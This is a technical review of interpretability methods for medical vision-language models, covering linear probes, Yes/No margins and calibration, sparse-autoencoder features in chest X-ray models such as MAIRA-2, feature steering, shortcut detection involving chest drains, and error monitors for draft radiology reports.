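A successful probe shows that information about the label can be decoded from a hidden state, but not that the model uses that information, as Kale and Bajwa acknowledge. The decoder computes its scores for "Yes" and "No" with its own weights, which may not respond to the direction the probe found, so a finding could be decodable and still have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the hidden state along that direction and see whether the answer changes.

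A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the finding may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't detect, or it may be in the hidden states of the image tokens but not in that of the answer token. Kale and Bajwa probed only the answer token, so even a score of 0.5 would not have shown that Qwen had failed to encode pneumothorax.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a model's final answers rarely matched that of the probe at its last layer. The answers were sometimes less accurate, as expected if the model failed to use information in its hidden states, but occasionally they were more accurate. A probe's score is therefore not an upper limit on how well the model can answer.

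A hospital could in principle use the probe's output instead of the model's answer. For Qwen, even a modest probe would beat a model that always answers "No". But a probe needs labelled films for every finding, and anyone who has them can fit a classifier directly to an image encoder. On SIIM-ACR, Li and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.913 with MedSigLIP, 0.915 with RAD-DINO and 0.964 with Ark+. Kale and Bajwa's best answer-token probe reached 0.891. The comparison is uneven, because Li and colleagues fitted their probes to about 3,000 films and Kale and Bajwa to about 700. Still, nothing so far suggests that the answer token is the best place to detect a pneumothorax. Probing it is more useful for working out why a particular model answers wrongly.

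## Why a finding the model encodes can be missing from its answer

A model may answer "No" to a film that shows a pneumothorax for at least four reasons, and each needs a different repair:

- The hidden states hold too little information about the finding. The model then needs a better image encoder or more training.
- The information reaches the answer, but the model demands too much evidence before it answers "Yes". Moving the threshold would help.
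- The final hidden state holds the information in a direction that has no effect on the answer. A probe could still read it, but no threshold would recover it.
- The image tokens hold the information, but the layers in between don't carry it to the token where the model answers.

### How a hidden state becomes "Yes" or "No"

The decoder has one output vector for every entry in its vocabulary. To score an entry, it multiplies that vector by the final hidden state *h*, so *z_Yes = u_Yes·h* and *z_No = u_No·h*. The Yes/No margin is the difference between the two scores:

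*m = z_Yes − z_No = (u_Yes − u_No)·h = u·h*

If the model has to choose between the two tokens, it answers "Yes" when *m* is above zero and "No" when it is below. The hidden state contains thousands of numbers, but they affect the choice only through this weighted sum.

A linear probe computes *w·h + b*, which has the same form, but researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled films. The model's *u* comes from its own training, and its cut-off is always zero. The model can therefore fail where a probe succeeds, either because *u* points in the wrong direction or because zero is the wrong cut-off.

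As an invented example, suppose the hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 when the film shows a pneumothorax and −1 when it does not, and the second is always 5. With *u* = (1, −1), the margin is −4 for positive films and −6 for negative ones, so the model always answers "No", but moving the cut-off from 0 to −5 would make every answer correct. With *u* = (0, −1), the margin is −5 for every film, so no cut-off can separate them. A probe with *w* = (1, 0) would separate the films perfectly in both cases.

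The margin describes a forced choice, but in practice models write free text. The two usually agree. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), which tested medical models on 10,000 MIMIC-CXR films and a set of eye scans, reports that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first token closely matched the full answer. However, in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter text-only model was right 94.3% of the time in a forced choice but only 84.8% in free text, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 free-text responses contained neither answer.

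### Miscalibration and misalignment

Villuri and colleagues call a wrong cut-off miscalibration and a wrong direction misalignment. Miscalibration in this sense concerns where the margins lie relative to zero, not whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To tell the two failures apart, they compare the AUROC of the margin with that of a probe:

| Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Failure | What could help |
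|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Miscalibration | A new threshold |
| Near 0.5 | High | Misalignment | Access to the hidden states |
| Low | Low | No readable information | Neither |

Their clearest case is Qwen3-0.6B, a text-only model with 0.6 billion parameters. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "Yes" every time because the margin of "Yes" over "No" was always positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.964.

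The failure was therefore mostly miscalibration. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on some logical structures and tested it on others, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin almost exactly to zero, largely preserved the margins' order, and raised accuracy to 81.9%. Only a probe could recover the gap between 0.887 and 0.964. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the gap was 0.010.

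The best threshold depends on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy was lower when the margins were shifted further from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the margins' AUROC varied much less. A threshold fitted to one wording worked only partly for another, so a hospital that changed its prompt would have to fit a new threshold.

Arbitrary letter labels can cause a worse problem by reversing the model's ranking of cases. With one order of options, the 4-billion-parameter model had a margin AUROC of 0.03, so it almost always ranked positive cases below negative ones. Chest models that answer by letter, such as CheXOne, need a check for this because moving the threshold cannot correct a reversed ranking.

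These were text-only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were artificial, with exact labels. Part of the signal also came from how plausible a conclusion sounded, since a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817 when the model was not given the premises. It is safer to apply the method to radiographs than to assume the results hold for them.

### How much accuracy an AUROC allows

An AUROC above 0.5 shows that a score carries some information, but not how accurate the answers could become with a better threshold. A simple model gives an estimate. Assume that the scores of positive and negative films follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and let *d* be the distance between their means in standard deviations. Then:

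*AUROC = Φ(d / √2)*

*best balanced accuracy = Φ(d / 2)*

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The best threshold lies halfway between the two means, where recall and specificity are equal. For an AUROC of 0.586, *d* is 0.31 and the best balanced accuracy is Φ(0.155), or about 56%.

| AUROC | Measured on pneumothorax | *d* | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
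| 0.586 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B's margin, ChestX-ray14 | 0.31 | 56% |
| 0.716 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B's probe, SIIM-ACR | 0.81 | 66% |
| 0.891 | MedGemma-4B's probe, SIIM-ACR | 1.74 | 81% |

The estimate comes close to what Villuri and colleagues measured after fitting a threshold. Qwen3-0.6B's margin AUROC of 0.887 gives an estimate of 80%, and they measured 81.0%. The 8-billion-parameter version's margin AUROC of 0.980 gives an estimate of 93%, and they measured 94.2%.

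Even the best of these scores would be hard to use in a hospital. Suppose 50 of 1,000 films show a pneumothorax. At the best threshold, a score with an AUROC of 0.891 would find 40 of them, miss 10 and raise about 180 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% of them would raise about 440 false alarms among the 950 films without a pneumothorax. With an AUROC of 0.716, it would raise about 760. A probe can therefore provide convincing evidence that a finding is decodable and still be too inaccurate to rule it out.

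### The pneumothorax margins

Kale and Bajwa used probes and also measured margins in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, the study in which HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed every pneumothorax. The table covers the 432 positive and 432 negative ChestX-ray14 films. P(Yes) is the probability of "Yes" when only "Yes" and "No" are considered, and confidence is the probability of the answer the model gave.

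| Model | Mean P(Yes), positive films | Mean margin, positive films | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.368 | −3.19 | 0.795 | 0.819 | 99.2% | 66.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.715 | +1.41 | 0.841 | 0.786 | 84.1% | 76.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.253 | −1.10 | 0.641 | 0.613 | 75.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.026 | −3.91 | 0.586 | 0.545 | 97.6% | 50.0% |

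On films that all show a pneumothorax, Qwen's mean margin was −3.91, the most negative for any of the seven findings tested. This corresponds to odds of about 50 to 1 against "Yes". Kale and Bajwa conclude that the failing models' answers are strongly negative for pneumothorax, not close to the decision boundary. That is true of Qwen, but HuatuoGPT-Vision's mean margin corresponds to odds of only 3 to 1.

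A strongly negative average margin does not by itself mean a model is broken. MedGemma's average is −3.19, yet it found 37.7% of the pneumothoraces, because it assigns a probability near 100% to its answer, whether that is yes or no. Some negative offset is also reasonable. If 5% of films show a pneumothorax, a model with no other information about a film should have a margin of ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9.

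The gap between Qwen's confidence (97.6%) and its accuracy (50.0%) depends on the share of films that are positive, which was half in this test. If only 5% were positive, a model that always answered "No" with the same confidence would be right 95% of the time and would look well calibrated, but it would still miss every pneumothorax. Good calibration on ordinary hospital films therefore does not rule out this failure.

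Kale and Bajwa claim that the models suppress the finding at the output. A wrong threshold is not enough to support this claim, which requires the hidden state to contain useful information that the margin lacks. The ChestX-ray14 results show no sign of such information, since the probe did worse than the margin for both failing models (0.545 against 0.586 for Qwen, and 0.613 against 0.641 for HuatuoGPT-Vision). Only MedGemma's probe did better than its margin, by 0.024, and the probe's confidence interval (0.791 to 0.848) includes the margin's score.

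A probe can score lower than the margin if it is trained on too few films. The margin is a weighted sum of the final hidden state, so with enough films a probe could learn the same weights and at least match it. Kale and Bajwa's probes had to estimate thousands of weights from about 700 films, so their scores probably understate what the hidden states contain. A larger sample might reveal information that the margins miss.

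Kale and Bajwa also offer a milder explanation, that the margin contains the information and only the threshold is wrong. The margin does contain some information, but not much. Under the normal model, the best threshold would raise Qwen's balanced accuracy from 50% to 56% and HuatuoGPT-Vision's to 60%. Even that improvement may come from chest drains rather than the lung, since drains alone could give an AUROC of about 0.59, similar to that of Qwen's margin.

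MedGemma could gain more from a better threshold. Based on its margin AUROC, its balanced accuracy could rise from 66.3% to about 72%. Lingshu would gain nothing, because its balanced accuracy of 76.7% is already slightly above the 76% that the normal model predicts for the best threshold.

With the one-word prompt, HuatuoGPT-Vision's recall and false alarms for nodules and effusions rose together. This is consistent with a change of threshold if the margins barely distinguished positive from negative films. For pneumothorax, the model's balanced accuracy stayed near chance, between 0.500 and 0.512, under all four prompts.

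Other models also give one-sided answers. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Mistral-Small-4-119B answered "Yes" to only 8.4% of the questions about findings. Ranking the margins would show whether a new threshold would help, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

### What the SIIM-ACR results leave open

The best evidence for suppression comes from SIIM-ACR, where the probes scored 0.716 for Qwen and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Kale and Bajwa report margins only for ChestX-ray14, so their results don't show whether the failure on SIIM-ACR is miscalibration or misalignment. If Qwen's margin AUROC on SIIM-ACR is also about 0.72, the failure is miscalibration, and a new threshold could raise its balanced accuracy to about 66%. If it is near 0.5, the failure is misalignment, and only access to the hidden states could help. Anyone who reruns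 the models can record the margins with almost no extra work.

For the other two models, the margin AUROC can be estimated from their answers. Under the normal model, *d* is the sum of Φ⁻¹(recall) and Φ⁻¹(specificity), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Lingshu's recall of 0.861 and specificity of 0.750 give a *d* of 1.76 and a margin AUROC of about 0.89, above its probe's 0.851. MedGemma's recall of 0.470 and specificity of 0.951 give a margin AUROC of about 0.87, close to its probe's 0.891.

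These estimates suggest that both models already use most of the information the probes can detect. MedGemma's misses on SIIM-ACR look largely like a threshold problem, since the same ranking with a better threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 79% instead of 71%. The method does not work for Qwen or HuatuoGPT-Vision because they answer "No" to every film, so their rankings can't be estimated from their answers.

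Even clear misalignment on SIIM-ACR would not prove that the output is at fault, because the probes may be detecting chest tubes. The question asks about a pneumothorax, so a correct answer should not depend on the tube. To demonstrate suppression, researchers would need a probe that clearly exceeds the margin on films without a tube.

### Evidence from other images and tasks

The margin and the answer-token probe both miss information that stays in the image tokens. In most VLMs, the image comes before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the image tokens describe the picture without reference to the question. Attention must then carry the relevant information to the answer token.

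This transfer seems to fail often for ordinary photographs. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tested two general VLMs on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects. When a model was wrong, a probe checked whether the image tokens identified the object and favoured the correct word over the alternatives, such as "red" over "green" for a traffic light. The tokens did both in 70.0% of the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model that missed every pneumothorax, and in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors.

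A probe can be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds. They added noise to the object and counted how often the probe stopped finding evidence:

*share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (share without detected evidence, original image) / (share without detected evidence, noisy image)*

The bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They hold only if the probe detects no evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. That assumption is questionable. Bananas are usually yellow, so a probe might favour "yellow" for a banana even if the image tokens had lost the colour. Noise hides the banana as well as its colour, so testing with noise could overstate how well the probe detects missing evidence.

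An intervention by Veikherman and colleagues gives some independent support. Increasing the attention from text tokens to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but about three quarters of the supposedly recoverable errors remained, and the method requires knowing where the object is. The percentages also should not be applied to radiographs, because the colour of a traffic light is much easier to encode than the thin edge of a collapsed lung.

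There is a similar gap between probes and answers on medical questions. In *MedProb*, the general model Gemma-4B chose the right answer 57.1% of the time on average, while a probe on its hidden states was right 79.5% of the time. But the probe was fitted on up to 1,000 labelled examples that the model didn't have. In two other models, probes fitted with blank images were still right 67% to 68% of the time on the two radiology question sets, so some of the probes' accuracy came from patterns in the questions.

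*MedProb*'s fairer test compared the probes with models that had themselves been trained on the labelled questions. The probes still scored higher on both radiology sets (84.7% against 79.5% and 70.3% against 59.5%), but not on questions about microscope images. These results are reasonable evidence that some medical VLMs fail to use information in their hidden states, though they do not isolate chest findings.

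On the questions in *MedProb*, probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B started near chance, improved with depth and peaked at layer 28, the last one. These results also cast doubt on the idea that the model generally loses medical information on the way to the output. So if the pneumothorax signal really fades after layer 1, the fading is specific to certain findings or films.

A model can also have every fact it needs and still combine them wrongly. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed general VLMs grids of cards listing items' prices, weights and other attributes, and asked for a set of items that met several conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every attribute correctly in 362 of the 400 eight-card grids, but chose a valid set in only 5.8% of those 362. Probes partly predicted which items belonged to the right set, with average AUROCs between 0.685 and 0.729 for four models.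 Dai and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models had solved the problem internally.

They also tested by which layer the model needs the correct information. They took pairs of nearly identical grids where Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved one and failed the other, and copied the hidden states of the whole prompt from the successful run into the failed one. For grids of four cards, copying at the first layer corrected 96% of the failures. Copying at block 24 still corrected 88%, but copying at block 27 corrected only 3%, probably because most of the information needed from the prompt had already reached the answer tokens. They selected pairs in which a small change made the model fail, so the result shows at which layers a repair can work, but not where ordinary errors begin.

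Reading a chest film also requires combining evidence. A radiologist has to judge whether a thin line is the edge of a pneumothorax or a skin fold, and whether a large heart shadow reflects an enlarged heart or the magnification of a bedside film. A model might encode each clue but combine them incorrectly, and changing the threshold or improving the probe for one clue would not be enough to correct that error.

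Finally, a hidden state may encode a strong association instead of the truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied this in text-only models in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together. To separate such errors from those unrelated to anything the model had learned about the person, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the prediction changed.

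In LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token distinguished correct answers from unrelated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.69 for errors that came from learned associations, such as "Chicago". Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the result is true. Nobody has run the same test on radiographs. If the result carries over, the hidden state for a false "pneumothorax" prompted by a chest drain could look much like the hidden state for a correct one, because the model would reach both through an association it learned from real reports.

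## Breaking hidden states into named features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits hidden states into thousands of features without using labels, and researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. A linear probe can test only for a finding that a researcher has chosen and labelled, so it would not reveal that a model also encodes a marker in the corner of the film or the phrase "compared with the prior study".

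### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns a hidden state *h* into a longer list of feature strengths *f*, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the hidden state:

*f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)*

*ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec*

The function σ sets negative values to zero. In many versions it also keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of *W_dec* is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt state *ĥ* is a constant plus a few directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the reconstruction error:

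*loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i*

The second term charges for active features. Versions that keep only the *k* largest don't need it.

The method assumes superposition, meaning that a model stores more concepts than its hidden state has numbers by giving them overlapping directions. In an invented example, a hidden state has two numbers, but the model represents an effusion along (1, 0), a pacemaker along (0, 1) and a chest tube along (0.7, 0.7). The state (2.1, 2.1) could mean a chest tube at strength 3, or an effusion and a pacemaker at strength 2.1 each. The SAE will represent the state as a chest tube because one feature at strength 3 is penalized less than two at 2.1.

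This tendency can cause problems in radiology, where some things nearly always occur together. If most films with a pneumothorax also show a drain, a single feature for both can give a lower loss than two separate features. The loss does not require the SAE to represent the disease separately from its treatment.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a medical image encoder called BiomedParse and on a copy with random weights. The best SAE explained 94.1% of the variance for the real encoder and 91.5% for the random one. But at recognising anatomy, the real encoder's features reached an AUROC of about 0.82, while the random encoder's features reached no more than 0.65.

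### Naming a feature and scoring the name

The SAE numbers its features but does not name them. Researchers usually leave that to a language model:

1. Collect examples that activate the feature strongly and examples that don't activate it.
2. Ask a language model to describe briefly what the active examples have in common.
3. Give a language model this description and new examples, and ask which ones should activate the feature.
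4. Compare its answers with the SAE's actual activations.

A good name lets a scorer predict which new examples will activate the feature. If the feature is active on half of them, a scorer that tosses a coin gets an F1 of 0.5. A scorer that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A name vague enough to fit every report can therefore get a higher F1 than a coin toss without being informative.

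### Reports built from image features

SAE-Rad, introduced in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024), was an early attempt to put such features to practical use. The RAD-DINO encoder summarises a whole film as a vector of 768 numbers, which an SAE was trained to split into 49,152 features. For each feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the radiologists' reports on the films that activated it most and wrote a description. To report on a new film, the system collects the descriptions of the active features and Claude combines them into a report, so the method doesn't require training a language model on radiographs.

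The table gives two scores on MIMIC-CXR. RadFact F1 combines logical precision and recall, and the second column is the average F1 across 14 findings. The baseline in the first row copies the report of the most similar training film. The MAIRA scores come from those models' papers.

| System | RadFact F1 | Average F1, 14 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Copied report | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 |
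| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| MAIRA-1 | 47.8 | 38.6 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

SAE-Rad roughly matched CheXagent, an openly available VLM for chest films, on RadFact and clearly beat it on the 14 findings. But CheXagent is a weak baseline for the findings, since even copied reports scored higher. One radiologist edited 165 sentences from 30 reports and found about half as many clinically significant errors in SAE-Rad's text as in the others', but 30 reports are too few to support a firm conclusion.

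Abdulaal and colleagues describe SAE-Rad as "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder. This is true of the features, which come directly from the encoder's vector, but not of their written descriptions. Each description summarises whole reports, so it can include anything that tends to accompany the feature. It is also based on the films with the strongest activation, but the system uses it for any film that passes the threshold, so a report could describe a faint sign as if it were severe.

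The best evidence for the features themselves comes from an experiment with generated images. Abdulaal and colleagues changed the strength of one feature, rebuilt the encoder's vector and used an image generator to produce the matching radiograph. Changing the pacemaker feature added or removed a pacemaker, and changing the cardiomegaly feature altered the size of the heart. They illustrate the method with these two features out of 49,152.

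### The features inside MAIRA-2

In July 2025, Bouzid and colleagues applied the method to MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 15, in the middle of the decoder, because earlier work on language models had found the most abstract features in middle layers.

The researchers ran 158,555 MIMIC-CXR samples through the model, including the radiologists' findings. They discarded the fixed wording of the prompt and all but the last image token of each film, the only one that can draw on the whole film. This left 34.7 million token states, or about 219 per sample, of which at most three come from images.

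The SAE has 16,384 features, four times the number of values in the hidden state, and about 256 are active at a time. It is a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to rebuild the hidden state from the full set of features and also from several smaller subsets. This should keep one concept from splitting across many features. Bouzid and colleagues later noticed that they had put the subsets in the wrong order, which seems to have made the features slightly harder to interpret.

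GPT-4o named each feature from 50 passages of text and scored the name on up to 200 others. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which Bouzid and colleagues treat as chance. Always answering "yes" would give 0.67, so probably more than 46% of the names carry no information. For example, one feature was active in 86.8% of a sample of token states. Its name referred to detailed comparison with earlier images, and its F1 was 0.67.

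The best names are quite specific. One feature activates on descriptions of chest tube placement or removal (F1 0.96), another on a raised half of the diaphragm (0.97), and another on a winding or calcified aorta (0.89). Other features concern style, such as the use of "however" to introduce a possible problem (0.93). Several features are more specific than the 14 CheXpert labels, so a researcher relying on those labels would not have probed for them.

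These features can be very rare. The diaphragm feature was active in 159 of 500,000 token states. Atelectasis has two features, and the raised diaphragm has at least two. Another 17 features share a single name about comparing current and earlier images, with a low F1 of 0.50. GPT-4o may have used the most typical content of a radiology report to name features when it could find no pattern, so the low scores don't prove that those features are meaningless.

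### Strengthening and suppressing features

A name describes when a feature is active, not what it does to the report. To test the effect, Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 by adding a multiple of a feature's direction *d* to the hidden state of every token at each step of writing:

*h′ = h + αd*

They used α = 10 to strengthen a feature and α = −10 to suppress it. They tested 67 features, most with high-scoring names, on 7,906 studies. GPT-4o then compared each steered report with the original and judged how much the named concept had changed (on-target) and how much anything else had changed (off-target).

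Features rarely changed only the concept they were named for. The most successful feature, for clear lungs, did so in 11.3% of reports. The effusion feature changed both effusion and other content in 27.4%. The features for rib fractures, scoliosis and telephoned results changed other content in more than half of the reports and almost never changed the concept they were named for. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change at all. Some of these were probably not failures. For example, if a report already describes effusions on both sides, an effusion feature has little to add.

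The four cases below all come from strengthening a feature.

| Feature | Name's F1 | Original report | Steered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with earlier films | 0.79 | Lung volumes lower than before, heart outline unchanged | Lung volumes low, heart outline unremarkable |
| Pleural effusion | 0.84 | No effusion; patch at left base may be infection | Small left effusion; patch may be atelectasis, infection not excluded |
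| Clear lungs | 0.87 | New patch in right lung, concerning for pneumonia | Lungs clear |
| Results given by telephone | 0.86 | Small right effusion, no pneumothorax | Adds a right pneumothorax and a left effusion |

GPT-4o gave the clear-lungs case full marks (1.0 for on-target change and 0 for off-target change), even though the steered report no longer mentioned a possible pneumonia. These scores measure control over the text, not whether the new report matches the film. The effusion case would count as a hallucination if the original report was right.

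Bouzid and colleagues looked for features that steer well, so a typical feature would probably do worse. Off-target changes also need a baseline, which could be measured by adding a random vector of the same length and seeing how much the report changes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues later used SAE steering to reduce errors in reports.

### Features that follow the wording

GPT-4o named MAIRA-2's features from text in which a placeholder replaced each radiograph, because Bouzid and colleagues doubted that it could read chest films reliably. Two of the high-scoring names, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.88, describe image placeholders in double square brackets. The brackets only marked the token GPT-4o was meant to look at. These features fire on image tokens, where one would hope to find visual concepts, but their names don't identify what in the image activates them.

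A high score also leaves open whether the chest tube feature responds to a tube on the film or to the words "chest tube" earlier in the report. Since the radiologist's words describe the film, the activations would be nearly the same in either case. Scoring names from text may even favour features that follow the wording, while a purely visual feature could end up among the 46%. One way to tell the two apart would be to keep the text fixed and swap the film.

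In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) instead kept the film fixed and changed the wording of the question, using the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. They collected 158 cases in which the model switched between "Yes" and "No" when the question was rephrased without changing its meaning. Using a ready-made SAE for general Gemma models, they found that feature 3818 at layer 17 tracks how the question is framed. The film is identical in both versions, so the difference in the feature can only come from the wording.

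The feature also affects the answer. Removing its contribution undid an average of 45% of the shift in the Yes/No margin and reversed 15% of the switched answers. Holding it at a fixed value throughout cut the rate of switched answers by 31% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Most of the switches remained, so other features or layers must contribute too.

Even a system that appears to explain images can draw on text. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use transcoders to try to explain a chest film classifier. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a different vector, here the classifier's internal representation, instead of rebuilding its own input. They trained 100 transcoders with 15,000 features each and cut the resulting 1.5 million candidates to about 5,000 patterns, such as cardiac, pleural and device patterns. Each prediction is a weighted sum of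 20 to 50 patterns, so a doctor could in principle see what contributed to it.

The transcoders receive the radiologist's report along with the film, and the labels come from the Impression section of the same report. A pattern could therefore predict "effusion" because the report contains the word. A new film has no report yet, so it is unclear how well the patterns would work in practice. Tang and colleagues give an accuracy of 0.88 for the original classifier, not for the version built from patterns. They planned to name the patterns and have radiologists validate them, but had not yet done so.

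### Naming features from images

A multimodal model can name features from the films themselves. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on MedCLIP's image vectors. They gave MedGemma the films that most activated each feature and used it to generate a name. They then gave it a mix of activating and non-activating films and prompted it to pick out those that matched the name.

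When Renzulli and colleagues named the SAE's features, MedGemma was right more than 70% of the time for 21 distinct names, compared with two names when they labelled the individual numbers in MedCLIP's vectors. Accuracy fell when they shuffled the names among the features, which suggests that the names carry real information. But the SAE had 8,192 features, 30% of which never fired, so 21 names is a very small yield. A low score is hard to interpret because the feature may be incoherent, the name may be wrong or MedGemma may have misread the films.

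Wesp and colleagues had more success, but on easier material. They used 909,873 CT and MRI slices of normal anatomy from across the body. MedGemma-27B named the 100 most consistent features of each encoder, and a second run of the same model tried to pick each feature's name from five options. It picked correctly for 83 features of DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder, and 70 of BiomedParse, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. The second run was given the same images as the first, so the test doesn't show that the names predict activation on new images. The wrong options were also names of randomly chosen features, and telling a brain from an abdomen is much easier than telling atelectasis from pneumonia.

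Ten features recover about 73% of BiomedParse's performance above chance, which is a useful amount from so few features. The reported figure of 87.8% is higher because it is a share of the full AUROC of 0.907, and random guessing, at 0.5, would already recover 55% of that.

### Finding shortcuts among the features

Several feature names in *MedSAE* combine a disease with equipment. One describes a severe right-sided pneumothorax with air under the skin and several lines or tubes in place, and another links oedema (fluid in the lungs) to a cardiac device. Such a feature might activate for the disease, the equipment or only the combination. This ambiguity makes the explanation much less useful to a doctor who wants to know why a model reported a pneumothorax. It is also a warning to developers that the model may have learned a shortcut.

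In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) from the interpretability company Goodfire tested whether an AI agent could find shortcuts by sorting features. They built a training set of 1,152 CheXpert films in which all 576 films with a pneumothorax showed a drain and none of the others did.

They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the outputs of RAD-DINO and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 examined what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10. When asked to look for tubes, drains, catheters and lines, the agent scored 24 features at 8 or higher. When asked to look for any cue that was not itself evidence of a pneumothorax, it scored 38 features that high. The cues it found in this second version included ECG leads, text printed on the film and the image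 border, as well as chest drains.

The next step was to stop the classifier from using these cues. Fel and colleagues ranked 600 other films by how strongly they activated the selected features. They subtracted the average RAD-DINO vector of the low-ranking films from that of the high-ranking ones to get a direction *v* for the shortcut. The classifier was a weighted sum of RAD-DINO's output, with weights *w*, and in the simplest version they trained it with an added penalty:

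*loss = classification loss + λ(w·v)²*

The penalty pushes the weights towards having no component along *v*, so a drain should no longer affect the answer. RAD-DINO stays frozen, so it still encodes the drain.

The test set had 25 films for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and the main score was accuracy in the worst of these four groups. Ordinary training on the 1,152 films gave 33.3%. Training on a set in which drains did not predict the label gave 56.0%, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that without such a set. Small differences between methods mean little, since 56% of 25 films is 14 films. Even the corrected classifiers would be too inaccurate for hospital use.

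The method also depends on drain labels, although Fel and colleagues call it "autonomous". The agent did not see the labels, but the researchers needed them to balance the 600 films and choose the best settings. A developer facing an unknown shortcut would have no such labels. The agent also probably cannot always tell disease from shortcut, since Claude Opus 5.5 missed most of the pneumothoraces in the tests by Gurram and colleagues. Drains and printed text are easy to recognise, but a subtle cue such as the patient's position may not be.

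Blocking eight directions worked better than blocking one. Drains run at different angles and on both sides of the chest, and the agents may also have found other cues that occur alongside drains. This adds to the doubt about Kale and Bajwa's check on their pneumothorax probes, which removed only one drain direction.

An SAE also examines only one layer, and shortcuts may appear at different depths. When Pedersen and colleagues probed MedCLIP on films from a Spanish hospital, confidence about pneumothorax jumped at the third of 16 blocks, much earlier than the jump they had linked to drains. They suggest the early jump reflects scanner differences, because uniform noise added to images in earlier experiments had also shown up in early layers. The evidence is thin because one of the two scanners contributed only four test films with a pneumothorax, and its films also carried a letter "R" in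 the corner. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) searches for shortcuts on a finer scale, in the individual attention heads of a chest X-ray encoder.

Such cues can go unnoticed when a model performs well on familiar data. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained small image encoders, some paired with a text encoder, and tested them on other collections. Classifiers trained on ChestX-ray14 reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88 on CheXpert, but linear probes could still recover from the image vectors which part of a collection a film came from. The probes' labels came from folder names, so they may not correspond to hospitals.

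When the models matched chest radiographs to reports from a new collection, the correct report was among the top ten of 6,800 entries about 0.2% of the time, close to the 0.15% expected from guessing. Bouaziz and colleagues present this as a failure outside the training data, but the models scored only about 0.25% on the collection they were trained on, so the change of data can't be the main reason for the poor results.

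Removing information about the source also reduced accuracy, and of the three methods they tried, the one that removed the most information reduced accuracy the most. The penalty that Fel and colleagues used may avoid some of this loss, since it leaves the information in the encoder and only discourages the classifier from using it.

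## Predicting errors from inside the model

A monitor is a program that gives each answer or finding a score, which should be high if it is wrong and low if it is right, so that a radiologist can check the riskiest ones first. A hospital can use these scores to catch a wrong sentence in a draft report without knowing which features produced it.

### Outputs, token probabilities and hidden states

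Output-only monitors use only the model's text, so they work even with commercial models whose weights are secret. Most send the model the same request several times, with tokens sampled at random, and check whether the answers agree. RadFlag compares each finding in a draft radiology report with other drafts generated from the same film, and flags any finding that those drafts don't support.

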